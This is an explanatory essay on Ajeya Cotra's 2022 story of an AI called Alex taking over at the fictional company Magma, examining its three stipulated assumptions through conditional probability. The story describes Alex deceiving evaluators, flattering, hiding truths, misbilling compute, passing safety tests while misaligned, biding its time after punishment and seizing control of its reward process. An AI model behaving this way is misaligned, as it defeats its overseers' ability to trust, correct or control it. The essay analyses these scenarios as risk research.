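# The three stipulated assumptions in Ajeya Cotra's 2022 story of an AI takeover by "Alex" at "Magma"

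## The 2022 essay and the story of Alex and Magma

In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, a long essay whose title states its thesis. It describes how developing very powerful AI could end in disaster even at a company that cares about safety. Cotra uses "takeover" to mean an uprising or coup in which AI systems permanently seize control from humans. She makes her case largely through a story. A fictional company, Magma, trains a single AI model, Alex, with methods close to those of 2022. Alex passes every safety test the company can devise, Magma sets a huge number of copies to work on research, and the copies eventually overthrow human control. Before telling the story, Cotra makes three stipulated assumptions about the world in which it happens.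 A stipulated assumption is a premise that an author adopts for the sake of argument and need not believe or defend.

Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy since July 2016 and was by then a senior research analyst. In September 2020 she had released a draft report on when AI might become powerful enough to transform the world, which she estimated partly by comparing neural networks with the human brain. By 2022 her attention had moved to the behaviour of such systems. The notice for a talk she gave that year, *Timelines for Transformative AI and Language Model Alignment*, describes her as thinking about how hard it may be to make AI systems pursue the right goals. Her employer was a large one: 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that counted the foundation as its biggest donor, put its grants for 2021 at about $350 million. (The foundation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and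 Cotra now studies loss-of-control risks at METR, which evaluates AI models.)

*Without specific countermeasures* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk, and on Cold Takes, the blog of Holden Karnofsky, who was then Cotra's manager and had co-founded Open Philanthropy. The LessWrong version has long appendices on technical replies to the argument, such as the proposal to hire better-informed people to judge the model.

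Cotra was writing for readers who already accepted that Magma's training method might work but disagreed with her about what it would produce. She had spoken to at least a few machine-learning researchers who thought her scenario a much likelier route to powerful AI than she did, but who put the risk of models seeking power against human wishes much lower. Her impression from informal conversations was that many researchers would bet on something like Magma's method, and that several major companies were already trying to scale it up. Many of the same people thought takeover was improbable and that ordinary safety work would prevent it in any case.

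### How training works

The essay's central term, transformative AI, means AI that could bring about a qualitatively different future by greatly speeding up science and technology. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could qualify without matching humans at every task. In 2022 Cotra thought the world could plausibly develop transformative AI within 15 to 30 years.

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. Deep learning, the technique behind the leading AI systems, instead searches for a program that does a task well, as Cotra loosely described it in an earlier guest post on Cold Takes. The search runs over the possible settings of a neural network's weights, which are the adjustable numbers in a long chain of simple arithmetic. Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* works through a toy network that takes in three numbers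 and gives out two. The network multiplies the three inputs by weights and adds the results, doing this twice with different weights (six in all). It replaces any negative total with zero, then repeats the procedure on the two totals (four more weights). Changing any of the ten weights changes what the network computes. The largest networks in regular use when she wrote had hundreds of billions of weights.

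Researchers train a network by gradient descent. They start from random weights, feed in some examples and score the output. They then calculate, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would have raised or lowered the score, and shift each weight a little in the direction that improves the score. They repeat this until the scores are good. Nobody specifies how to do the task, and the researchers usually know very little about how the resulting model works internally.

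The scores can come from several sources. If the task is to design a computer chip, researchers might score the network on how closely its design resembles a human engineer's, how highly an engineer rates the design, or how much energy the finished chip uses. The engineer's rating is a form of human feedback. Cotra pointed out that human feedback allows a model to surpass the people who judge it, because recognising good work is usually easier than producing it.

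Reinforcement learning is the form of training that matters most in the story. The model takes a series of actions and at some steps receives a reward, which is a number. Gradient descent then changes the model's weights so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. Cotra divides Alex's training into episodes, each a long string of steps, and has the training maximise the discounted sum of rewards up to the end of the current episode. If *r*₁ is the reward at the next step, *r*₂ the one after it and so on, that sum is *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Cotra means this sum when she writes that Alex "maximizes reward".

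Together, these pieces make up the method she calls human feedback on diverse tasks, or HFDT. Developers use reinforcement learning to train one large network on many hard tasks at once, such as writing software, writing novels, playing games and forecasting, with human judgments central to the reward. Some of the reward can be automatic. For a game, the evaluators may use the score, much as a boss may judge a salesperson largely by sales figures. Magma uses the simplest version, baseline HFDT, which combines only techniques that developers had already used on leading models by 2022.

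### The story in five steps

Magma wants a model that can do anything a human scientist could do at a computer, such as answering email, designing parts and training other models. For simplicity, Cotra assumes Alex takes in an image of the screen and outputs keystrokes.

The first step is training, in which Alex learns to predict what comes next in text and video, then to imitate a person using a computer, and then goes through reinforcement learning on a broad curriculum. Evaluators reward correct mathematics, efficient code and answers they believe to be truthful. In some games Alex can cheat without its opponent noticing, and winning that way may earn much less reward than losing honestly. When Magma's researchers catch the model doing something bad, they change the data or the rewards and check whether the behaviour has gone. This gives them behavioural safety, meaning acceptable behaviour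 in every situation they observe or test. All of this takes place in what Cotra calls the lab setting, where Alex runs on the company's own servers without access to the live internet and engineers can easily shut it down.

Second, the training turns Alex into a generally competent, creative planner. Alex's tasks are too varied, and the standard too high, for it to succeed with memorised tricks. Training therefore rewards a broad understanding of how the world works and the ability to find unexpected routes to distant goals, both of which carry over to new problems. Magma encourages both on purpose, since a model without them would be of little use for original research.

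Cotra treats these two steps as premises. The other three are what she thinks would follow from them by default.

In the third step, Alex develops what Cotra calls situational awareness: it knows that it is a model in training, how the training works, who runs it and what those people want to see. In a March 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, she stressed that she meant a kind of knowledge, like knowing physics or a programming language, and was not making a claim about consciousness. The essay describes a scale of situational awareness. Characters in video games have none, laboratory mice may have a dim sense that humans control their surroundings, and a dog can work out that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking. Alex is well beyond schoolchildren on this scale, near a law-firm associate who knows that drinking with colleagues after work will affect the decision on partnership. Alex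 can reach this level without brilliant deduction because it spends much of its training dealing with humans who rate its work, it can read about machine learning, and Magma wants it to do machine-learning research, which requires a detailed understanding of how people build systems like itself.

The fourth step follows because human judges make mistakes. If Alex knows the true answer to a question but its evaluators believe a false one, the false answer will earn more reward. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training a version of Alex in the 1400s. If it discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by hiding this. She gave 80,000 Hours a more modern example, in which a company asks a model to write code, gives it a fixed budget for experiments, and rewards it for good results at low cost. If the model can overspend and charge the excess to another team's account,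 the code will be better, and evaluators who don't notice the overspending will reward it.

Cotra argues that a model with Alex's abilities would behave in whatever way looks best to the people who give reward, and would knowingly go against their intent when that earns more reward. She calls this playing the training game, and says it is closely related to deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. When she writes that Alex is "incentivized" to play, she means only that playing would earn more reward than the alternatives. She separately claims that gradient descent would actually find this behaviour. Playing the game mostly means being helpful and passing safety tests. In the lab it does limited damage, because Alex does things that students and advertisers also do, such as flattering people, telling white lies and taking extra care over the parts of a job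 that someone will inspect.

The last step begins when Magma deploys Alex. In this deployment setting, hundreds of thousands or millions of copies act in the outside world through the internet, and training continues on the results. Each copy works far faster than a human researcher. Their work includes developing better chips and training methods and earning more money for hardware, which leads to more copies and more capable ones. Magma's staff can no longer follow what is happening. Cotra compares them to someone from the year 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can still give reward, but only based on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising or people seem better off.

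While humans could understand and correct what Alex did, it earned the most reward by pleasing them, with a little manipulation. Once the copies of Alex are strong enough to win a conflict, they can get more by taking over the process that determines reward and defending it against anyone who tries to take it back. Cotra's argument does not depend entirely on Alex wanting reward. Training might have given it quite different goals, just as evolution left humans wanting money and companionship rather than directly wanting to spread their genes. She argues that almost any such goal would be easier to pursue free of human control. If an early takeover attempt failed, Magma's obvious response would be to penalize the attempt with a large negative reward, but she expects this would mostly teach Alex to wait until it could be sure of success.

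Cotra called the story very unlikely to come true in exactly this form, and she simplified it in several other ways. She did not think making it more realistic would change the main conclusions, unless doing so changed one of the three assumptions.

### The three assumptions

The racing forward assumption is that AI companies will aggressively try to train "the most powerful and world-changing models that they can", and will not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined if they tried. In the story, Magma therefore does not stop once it has a very useful model.

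The "HFDT scales far" assumption is that if companies use HFDT to train ever larger models on more and harder tasks, they will eventually get models that can advance frontier science and technology on their own, and that keep growing more powerful afterwards. This requires changing only the size of the model and the nature of the tasks, not the basic training strategy.

The naive safety effort assumption is that companies work hard to make their models behave safely in day-to-day situations but are not especially vigilant about takeover. They take "only the most basic and obvious actions" to prevent it. Such a company would train its model not to produce prejudiced speech or accidentally delete a customer's code. It would not adopt specific countermeasures, meaning steps that a developer takes because of the risk of takeover and that go beyond the basic ones.

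If all three hold, Cotra argues, humanity is more likely than not to lose control to misaligned AI.

Retellings tend to reduce the second assumption to something like "the company trains its model with human feedback", leaving out that the training succeeds. In an October 2024 guide to its staff's writings on AI, for example, Open Philanthropy summed up the argument in one sentence, in which companies race to build the most powerful systems they can and use the most straightforward method Cotra could envision. A company could train a model on human feedback for years and end up with a good assistant that never does original science. Cotra herself listed ways in which HFDT might fail: the necessary model could be too large for anyone to afford, developers could run out of sufficiently hard and varied tasks, or the optimisation could run into trouble. Her assumption rules out these failures,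 so by the end of training many copies of Alex can radically accelerate research and could also defeat humanity if they tried.

Cotra considered the assumption that HFDT scales far plausible enough to examine closely, and said she would not defend it in the essay. She made the other two assumptions "not because I believe they are true", but because they gave a good starting point for discussing how to reduce the risk. She repeated this disclaimer when describing Magma's ambitions and again when describing its safety work. She did not vouch for these two assumptions, but she did not call them false either.

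Cotra made these assumptions because discussions of how likely a takeover was kept turning to how people would react to warning signs and whether anyone would build such dangerous systems in the first place. She wanted to set those questions aside and ask what would happen if nobody did more than basic safety work. She left it to Karnofsky to relax the assumptions, and his follow-up posts included *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, published in August 2022.

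## What a claim made under stipulated assumptions says

Cotra concludes what would happen if her three assumptions held, and leaves open whether they do. Someone who thinks one of the assumptions is false can therefore still agree with this conditional claim. Readers can easily confuse the question of what follows from the assumptions with the question of whether they are true.

### Supposing, asserting and simplifying

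To stipulate a premise is to suppose it. For example, a mathematician who wants to prove that no fraction equals the square root of two can begin by supposing that one does. The supposition is false, but making it is not a mistake, because the mathematician's purpose is to refute it.

The logician Kürbis (2023) argues in *Supposition* that making an assumption is a distinct speech act, alongside asserting and denying. Someone who asserts that AI companies will not pause should be able to give reasons for thinking so, and is wrong if the companies pause. Neither applies to someone who only supposes it, though critics can still object that the conclusions do not follow or that the premise was not worth exploring.

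Cotra's wording makes it easy to mistake her premises for predictions. She states the racing forward assumption in the future tense, as something companies "will" do. She tells the story of Alex in the present tense and, as she warns, with fewer caveats than usual. She asks readers to take its statements as what she imagines would happen by default. A sentence quoted on its own, such as one about Magma continuing to develop more powerful models, will look like a forecast.

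Stipulating a premise also differs from idealising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes idealisation as deliberately simplifying or distorting something complicated to make it easier to handle or understand. Some idealisations leave out detail, as when a model of the solar system tracks only the planets' positions. Others introduce something false, such as an ice rink without friction. Either way, the modeller usually hopes that the omission or distortion makes little difference to the answer.

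Cotra's story makes many simplifications. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run, while she expected real systems to develop through years of continuous training and use, with more division of labour between models. Alex also arrives in a world that earlier AI has hardly changed. She thought such simplifications left her main conclusions intact, but she noted one possible exception in a footnote. If other models nearly as intelligent as Alex already existed, they might supervise it better than humans could, though she doubted developers could easily turn this into a workable strategy.

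Economists have argued for decades about unrealistic assumptions, and their categories are helpful here. Milton Friedman defended such assumptions by arguing that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types. A negligibility assumption is that some factor has hardly any effect on the thing under study. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies the steps in developing the theory.

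Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, replaces the heuristic type with tractability assumptions, which people make because a problem would otherwise be harder or impossible to solve. For example, Robert Solow wanted to measure productivity growth but had no data on marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. He assumed perfect competition, under which marginal cost equals price, and prices are easy to look up.

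In these terms, the single giant training run is a negligibility assumption. The three stipulated assumptions are domain assumptions, because Cotra's argument applies to worlds in which they hold. Racing and naive effort also make her problem more tractable, because she doesn't have to forecast how people would react to danger. An assumption can both limit an argument's domain and make its problem more tractable, as Hindriks thinks Solow's assumption of constant returns to scale did. Cotra calls all three "simplifying assumptions". The label is slightly unfortunate because it suggests that relaxing them would change the outcome only a little, while a company that took the risk of takeover seriously might avoid it altogether.

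*Models in Science* describes one condition under which a conclusion that depends on an extreme assumption can tell us about milder cases. The closer a real system comes to the ideal one, the closer its behaviour must come to the ideal behaviour. Very smooth ice meets this condition, but it is less clear that an AI company with a nearly naive safety effort does. If the risk of takeover falls steadily as a company does more to prevent it, Cotra's story is a fair guide to a company that goes slightly beyond the basics. But in the story, punishing Alex for a failed coup mostly teaches it to wait for a better chance, so a bit more effort of that kind might achieve nothing. A reliable way of reading a model's intentions, however, might remove most of the risk at once.

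### The claim as a probability

Let *A* stand for "all three assumptions hold" and *T* for "AI systems take over". Cotra's claim is then

P(*T* | *A*) > ½,

where the left side means the probability of *T* given *A*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* traces the usual method for judging such a claim to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In 1929 he wrote that people who argue about "If *p*, will *q*?" add *p* hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and then argue about *q* on that basis. To apply this to Cotra's claim, imagine every future that seems possible, weighted by how likely it is. Cross out all those in which any of the three assumptions fails. P(*T* | *A*) is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to futures with a takeover. It makes no difference whether the crossing-out removed a tenth of the futures or nine tenths.

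This differs from the "if" of elementary logic, where "if *A*, then *B*" is false only when *A* is true and *B* is false. In the encyclopedia's example, someone is 90 percent sure that nobody will offer Sue a job, and thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that she would turn it down. In the logic-textbook sense, "if they offer it, she will decline" then has a probability of 91 percent, because it counts as true whenever she gets no offer. Similarly, a sceptic who gives Cotra's three assumptions a 10 percent chance, and thinks takeover would have only a 10 percent chance even if they held, would be 91 percent confident in the same sense that "if the assumptions hold, AI takes over", despite disagreeing with Cotra. The conditional-probability reading shows the disagreement, because the sceptic's figure is 10 percent and Cotra's is above 50.

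Someone who says "companies will surely be more careful than that" is therefore not disputing Cotra's claim, which is about what would happen if companies were no more careful than she assumes. Their point may be a good reason to worry less about takeover, but it concerns whether her assumptions will hold.

Adding a premise can also change a conditional probability drastically. A match will probably light if someone strikes it, but probably not if they dip it in water first. Similarly, a reader could accept Cotra's claim and still think takeover unlikely if the three assumptions held and Magma also had other models nearly as capable as Alex to help supervise it. Her "more likely than not" is an average over all the ways the three assumptions might come true, and Alex's story is just one of them.

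To get from the conditional claim to the overall risk, we need the formula for total probability:

P(*T*) = P(*T* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*T* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Cotra's claim puts a lower limit on P(*T* | *A*), the chance of a takeover if all three assumptions hold. It doesn't determine P(*A*), the chance that they all hold, or P(*T* | not *A*), the chance of a takeover if at least one of them fails.

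If one of the assumptions fails, we are not necessarily safe, because it could fail in very different ways. Companies might pause in time or take effective precautions, but they might also take precautions that don't work. Or human feedback on diverse tasks might never get far enough, and somebody might build transformative AI another way. Cotra's examples included joining up many small specialised models and training only on automatic rewards. She also noted that many researchers who were mostly optimistic about human feedback agreed that fully automatic rewards carried a high risk of misalignment. A world in which her second assumption failed could therefore be more dangerous than Magma's.

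### A worked example

The chance that all three assumptions hold is a product of several probabilities. Under a rule that goes back to Thomas Bayes, the probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given that the first happens. If 70 percent of the balls in a bag are red, and 60 percent of the red ones have a black spot, the chance of drawing a red ball with a spot is 42 percent.

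The following numbers are invented, and Cotra gave no such breakdown. Say there is a 0.5 chance that HFDT scales far. If it does, there is a 0.6 chance that companies race forward. If both of those hold, there is a 0.3 chance that companies make only a naive safety effort. And if all three hold, there is a 0.7 chance of takeover. Then

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063.

The three assumptions have a 9 percent chance of all holding, and takeovers under them contribute about 6 percentage points to the overall risk. The total also depends on the risk in the other 91 percent of futures, which doesn't affect whether Cotra's claim is true. The total is about 6 percent if those futures carry no risk, about 11 percent if they carry a 5 percent risk, and about 52 percent if they carry a 50 percent risk.

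Now change a single number. Suppose that where HFDT scales far and companies race, the chance that they make only a naive safety effort is 0.9 instead of 0.3. The contribution becomes

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.189,

or about 19 percent, three times as much.

Cotra had a reason to think this number might be high. When she introduced the naive safety effort assumption, she added that it could turn out to be "effectively accurate" if the racing forward assumption was accurate. Elsewhere she describes pressures that would have this effect. Some proposed safety methods have AI systems help people check difficult claims by breaking them into easier ones. Even if such methods work, they may need more computing power or data than baseline HFDT, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to cut corners. Magma could also lose a great deal by shutting Alex down after a warning sign if a competitor would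 deploy something similar.

The word "effectively" matters because companies might do far more than the basics and still get the same result. With the original 0.3, companies take specific countermeasures in the other 70 percent of futures where HFDT scales far and companies race. If they finish these too late, or can't afford to use them, takeover could be just as likely as under naive effort. All the futures with scaling and racing would then contribute 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21 percent, to the risk. So the naive safety effort assumption could be false in most of these futures and the risk would still be slightly higher than in the example with 0.9.

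Cotra's remark gives only the direction of this dependence. A company with a comfortable lead might race and also spend heavily on safety. Still, the connection makes it a mistake to estimate the three assumptions separately and multiply the results. Suppose naive effort has a 0.9 chance where HFDT scales and companies race, and only a 0.1 chance everywhere else. Its overall chance is then 0.34. Multiplying by 0.34 gives a contribution of about 7 percent, but the correct figure, which uses 0.9, is 19 percent. If Cotra is right about the pressures, racing and naive effort are closer to one unlikely event than to two separate ones.

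### Cotra's own estimate

Cotra did give one estimate of the overall risk in a comment under the LessWrong version of the essay, where she put her "personal probability of doom from AI" at "something like 25%". She was replying to a reader who wrote that AI safety articles, including this one, always left a feeling of futility. She said she did not think alignment research was hopeless.

Together with her conditional claim, this tells us something about how likely she thought the assumptions were. Suppose that every takeover counts as doom. Then the probability of takeover is at most 0.25, and takeovers under the three assumptions make up only part of it:

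0.25 ≥ P(*T*) ≥ P(*T* | *A*) × P(*A*) > ½ × P(*A*).

So P(*A*) must be below one half. To be consistent, Cotra had to think it more likely than not that at least one of her assumptions would fail.

Cotra's probability for the assumptions, P(*A*), was probably well below one half. It reaches one half only if takeover is barely more likely than not under the assumptions and impossible without them. If P(*T* | *A*) is 0.7, P(*A*) can be at most about 0.36. If there is also a 10 percent risk of takeover when an assumption fails, P(*A*) is one quarter. But "something like 25%" is a loose estimate, and if she would have accepted 30 percent just as readily, the upper limit on P(*A*) rises from 50 percent to 60 percent.

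Three assumptions can each be likely even when it is unlikely that all of them are true. If they are independent and each has a 75 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 42 percent. Cotra's 25 percent for all three together is therefore consistent with her calling the scaling assumption plausible.

The derivation fails if some takeovers would not count as doom, and Cotra allowed for that possibility. Another commenter asked why a superintelligence would bother to take over. She answered that she was not confident that an AI with godlike abilities would kill everyone, since it would give up very little by leaving Earth alone. She used "takeover" to mean what AI systems would do, while still vulnerable, to make sure that humans could not regain control. She thought this would probably involve some violence, but perhaps no more than past conquests by technologically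 advanced groups of humans.

Cotra did not define "doom" in the comment where she gave the 25 percent figure. The derivation holds if she meant any permanent loss of human control, but it weakens if she meant extinction. If only 80 percent of the takeovers under her assumptions ended in doom, P(*A*) could be as high as 62 percent. If half or fewer did, her two statements would place no limit on P(*A*).

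### Supposing a fact and learning it

So far "given *A*" has had its ordinary meaning in probability theory, where we treat *A* as something we have found out. But we can also suppose *A* by imagining that one event had been different and asking what would have followed, which can give a different answer. *Four Approaches to Supposition*, by Eva, Shear and Fitelson, uses a well-known example about the Kennedy assassination. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, as if we had just learned it, we conclude that somebody else did, because we know that Kennedy was shot. If we instead imagine that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would presumably have left Dallas unharmed.

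Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, give a numerical example of the difference. Alice works in an office where the chance of a fire is 0.5 percent. The alarm has a 98 percent chance of going off if there is a fire and a 15 percent chance if there isn't. If Alice supposes that the alarm is ringing as though she had learned that it was, her probability for a fire rises from 0.5 to 3.2 percent, and her probability for an evacuation rises from 16 to 98 percent. If she instead supposes that something outside set the alarm off, independently of any fire, her probability for an evacuation still rises to 98 percent, but her probability for a fire stays at 0.5 percent. Learning a fact can change the probabilities of both its causes and its effects, while an outside intervention, which is how Gebharter and colleagues model the second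 kind of supposing, changes only those of its effects.

One reader's objection to Cotra's essay depends on this difference. The reader thought she should have drawn more from her premise that companies are racing. If companies race to build the first very powerful AI instead of taking the time to build the best one, they presumably expect a large advantage from being first. In the reader's view, that expectation is evidence that the first such systems will have an unusually large impact. It also suggests that the companies are deliberately building the kind of system that would capture the advantage.

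The objection is sound if we treat racing as something we have learned. A large prize is one cause of racing, so racing is evidence that the prize is large. The strength of that evidence depends on whether companies would have raced anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 40 percent chance that the first systems will have an outsized impact, and that companies race with a probability of 0.8 if so and 0.5 if not. Learning that they are racing then raises the 40 percent to about 52 percent. If they would race with a probability of 0.75 even for a small prize, because of investors, prestige or mistaken hopes, it rises only to about 42 percent. In both cases, the objection if anything strengthens Cotra's conclusion, since first systems with an outsized impact would leave people less time to notice and correct a mistake.

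If we suppose racing as an outside intervention, the objection fails. We have set the companies racing ourselves, so we can't infer anything from it about their motives or the prize, just as Alice can't infer anything about fires from an alarm that somebody set off from outside. The point about building systems that capture the advantage mostly fails too, because it also relies on inferring the companies' motives. Part of that point is already in the premise, though, since the premise says companies are trying to build the most world-changing models they can. Cotra's remark about naive effort holds on either reading, because competitive pressure on safety work is an effect of racing, like the evacuation after the alarm.

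Cotra's wording doesn't make clear which kind of supposing she had in mind. She wrote that she wanted to understand "what would happen without preventive measures beyond basic and obvious ones", which sounds like an intervention. But she also described the chance of dangerous models as very high "conditional on this scenario", which is how people usually talk about ordinary conditional probability. She had no particular reason to choose between the two.

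The choice affects the arithmetic, because the total probability formula uses the version in which we learn that the assumptions hold. Learning this could be reassuring, since companies that race ahead with only basic precautions may have seen few signs of danger, and that may be because there is little danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the scaling assumption holds and that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If we forced companies to race with naive precautions, takeover would have a 0.9 chance in the hard case and a 0.3 chance in the easy one. The average is 0.6, so Cotra's claim would be true in the intervention sense. But suppose that, left to themselves, companies would behave this way only 10 percent of the time when alignment is hard, because warning signs would put them off, and 40 percent of the time when it is easy. Then learning that they are behaving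 this way makes it 80 percent likely that alignment is easy, and the chance of takeover falls to 0.42. With that figure in place of one half, her 25 percent would be consistent with a probability of up to about 60 percent for the three assumptions.

Cotra's story gives a reason to expect a smaller gap. Alex passes every safety test that Magma can devise, whatever it would do after deployment. If dangerous models look as good in the lab as safe ones, companies will race about as often when alignment is hard as when it is easy. We can then infer almost nothing about the danger from their racing, and the chance of takeover goes back to 0.6.

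## The assumption of a developer that does not pause

Under the racing forward assumption, Magma wants the most powerful model it can get and does not stop before that model could defeat humanity. Cotra contrasts Magma with a company that stops at a "quite powerful" model, which might imitate what people would do or excel in a fairly narrow field. Magma wants models that are, at least collectively, far more capable than humans and can reach ambitious goals in ways that humans can't anticipate.

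Cotra's wording, read literally, excludes any pause before the point where a model could defeat humanity. But a company that stops for two months and then continues still ends up with Alex. A pause changes the story only if it stops the company from reaching that dangerous point, or if the company uses the time to make Alex safer. In that second case, the naive safety effort assumption also fails.

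Cotra states the assumption about AI companies in general, but her story needs only one company that keeps going. Pausing would avoid the story's outcome only if every developer able to build something like Alex paused. If five such developers each had a 90 percent chance of stopping in time and decided independently, the chance that all five would stop would be only 59 percent. In practice, they would watch each other, and one company's decision to stop might reassure the others or tempt them to continue for a bigger prize. The purpose of an agreement between them is to make sure they all stop together.

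### Where the story depends on racing

Cotra uses the assumption to explain why Magma designs many of Alex's training tasks to encourage long-range planning and unconventional solutions. A more cautious company might leave those tasks out and accept a model that needs people to break its projects into short pieces.

One reader of the essay thought racing would have the opposite effect. The reader guessed that it is easier to train a model to care about near-term results, and that a company in a hurry would favour quick training. Alex would then probably be more short-sighted than the people who run Magma. This worry is reasonable for a company rushing out a product, but Cotra's Magma is racing towards models that do original research on their own, and research projects can take months or years. If Alex couldn't look that far ahead, Magma would not yet have what it wanted and would keep training.

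The assumption also helps explain why Alex knows so much about its own situation. Magma could try to hide from Alex that it is a model in training, such as by removing everything about machine learning from its data. Cotra says Magma wouldn't do this, given the assumptions of racing and naive safety effort. She thinks half-hearted censorship would fail anyway, because a model as intelligent as Alex could work out the truth from less obvious clues. Thorough censorship would greatly reduce Alex's economic value, since machine-learning research is one of the most lucrative jobs Magma has for it. So the assumption matters here mainly because it rules out a company that would accept a much less useful model.

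The story then depends on Magma deploying Alex on a huge scale, because the copies of Alex become powerful through their work in the outside world. Cotra's definition covers only training, and a company could train Alex without deploying it, but elsewhere in the essay she writes of companies that may "race forward to train and deploy" such models.

Magma does not try to halt this growth. Cotra attributes this to the racing forward assumption but adds that Magma might not be able to halt it even if it tried. If she is right, a decision to stop would work reliably only before deployment, while engineers can still easily shut Alex down.

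Under this assumption, a reader can't give the natural replies that Magma would pause after a scare, that governments would agree on a limit, or that Magma would finish Alex and then decide not to use it. Cotra still thought these possibilities mattered. At the end of the essay, she lists questions for researchers to take up if her argument has merit, including, "perhaps most importantly," how we would know that it is time to halt or slow AI development and how we would do it.

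### The hope that companies will stop in time

Cotra's impression was that many AI safety researchers were hoping, or even planning, for the racing forward assumption to be false, and that they expected AI companies to push ahead until they reached a "dangerous zone", then pause and become more careful. She was substantially less optimistic. If enormously powerful AI could be built, she expected somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race to build it, and everyone else to feel at least some pressure to build it first.

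The strength of that pressure depends on how close the competitors are. A company two years ahead of everyone else could spend a year on safety and still finish first, and Karnofsky's follow-up gives Magma some lead over its rivals. But a company can misjudge its lead, especially when competitors keep their best models secret.

A plan to pause before models become dangerous also requires somebody to recognise when that point is near. Cotra thought the evidence could easily stay ambiguous. Suppose researchers find bad behaviour in a model, train it away, and then find less and less of it. They would see this pattern if their methods worked, but also if the model had learned to anticipate their tests. Meanwhile, the models might be helping to cure diseases and cut carbon emissions, and giving whoever was ahead a drastic economic or military advantage. Companies might then need unmistakable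 evidence of danger before they stopped deploying such models, and they might never get it. For these reasons, Cotra wrote that the assumption "might end up being accurate".

Cotra thought that people across the world could coordinate to be more careful. This would probably take a lot of preparation, and she thought it much more likely if people agreed about the risks of racing. So she explored the assumption partly in the hope of making it false, much as a climate scientist might project what happens if nobody cuts emissions.

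### Would fear of liability prevent deployment?

One reader found the argument compelling but thought that, from the point of view of an optimistic machine-learning researcher, the deployment was the least believable part. The reader wrote that executives at large technology companies were already terrified of deploying open-ended models at scale because of legal liability and bad publicity, and that it was hard to imagine them filling a data centre with a "virtual civilization" of Alexes.

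Lawsuits and scandals punish a company for harms it survives, such as those from a model that encourages self-harm, and in Cotra's story Magma's ordinary safety work is good at removing these. Cotra expected that a company worried about safety in general, but not about takeover, would feel it was acting responsibly when it deployed its model. The threat of being sued for a takeover would add little deterrence, since there might be no functioning court afterwards.

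By late 2026, open-ended models were on the market, though executives might still have feared them because nobody can list everything that could go wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that its prospectus lists 88 risk factors, and that the first says its models have taken "harmful actions that no user or third party directed". The company had nevertheless earned $33 billion in revenue in the first nine months of the year. Caution affected who got Claude Mythos 5.2 but didn't stop its release. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted, while Fable 5.2, a variant of the same underlying model, is on wider release.

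A company can also use a model heavily without releasing it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that internal models were behind a recent acceleration of Anthropic's research, and that three of them had finished training between July and October 2026. When a company uses a model only for its own research, fewer outsiders are exposed to its mistakes, so lawsuits and embarrassing stories are less likely. Research is also the kind of work that makes Alex more powerful.

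The objection is stronger against the way Magma hands over control. In the story, staff soon lose track of what the copies are doing. At Anthropic, human researchers still directed the work in October 2026 and used the models mostly as assistants, although there were signs that the models' fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Fear of liability may well make a company reluctant to hand over its research in one step, but it is less likely to prevent a gradual handover, because each small step looks much like the one before.

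### The pace of research in late 2026

There is much better evidence about whether companies are speeding up than about whether they would stop. The most detailed evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data, including results from unreleased models, and let them interview staff. The researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

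Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. An index that combines many benchmarks gave 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but it might exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it called this number very uncertain. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident in this conclusion.

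Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. One would expect this kind of secrecy among close competitors.

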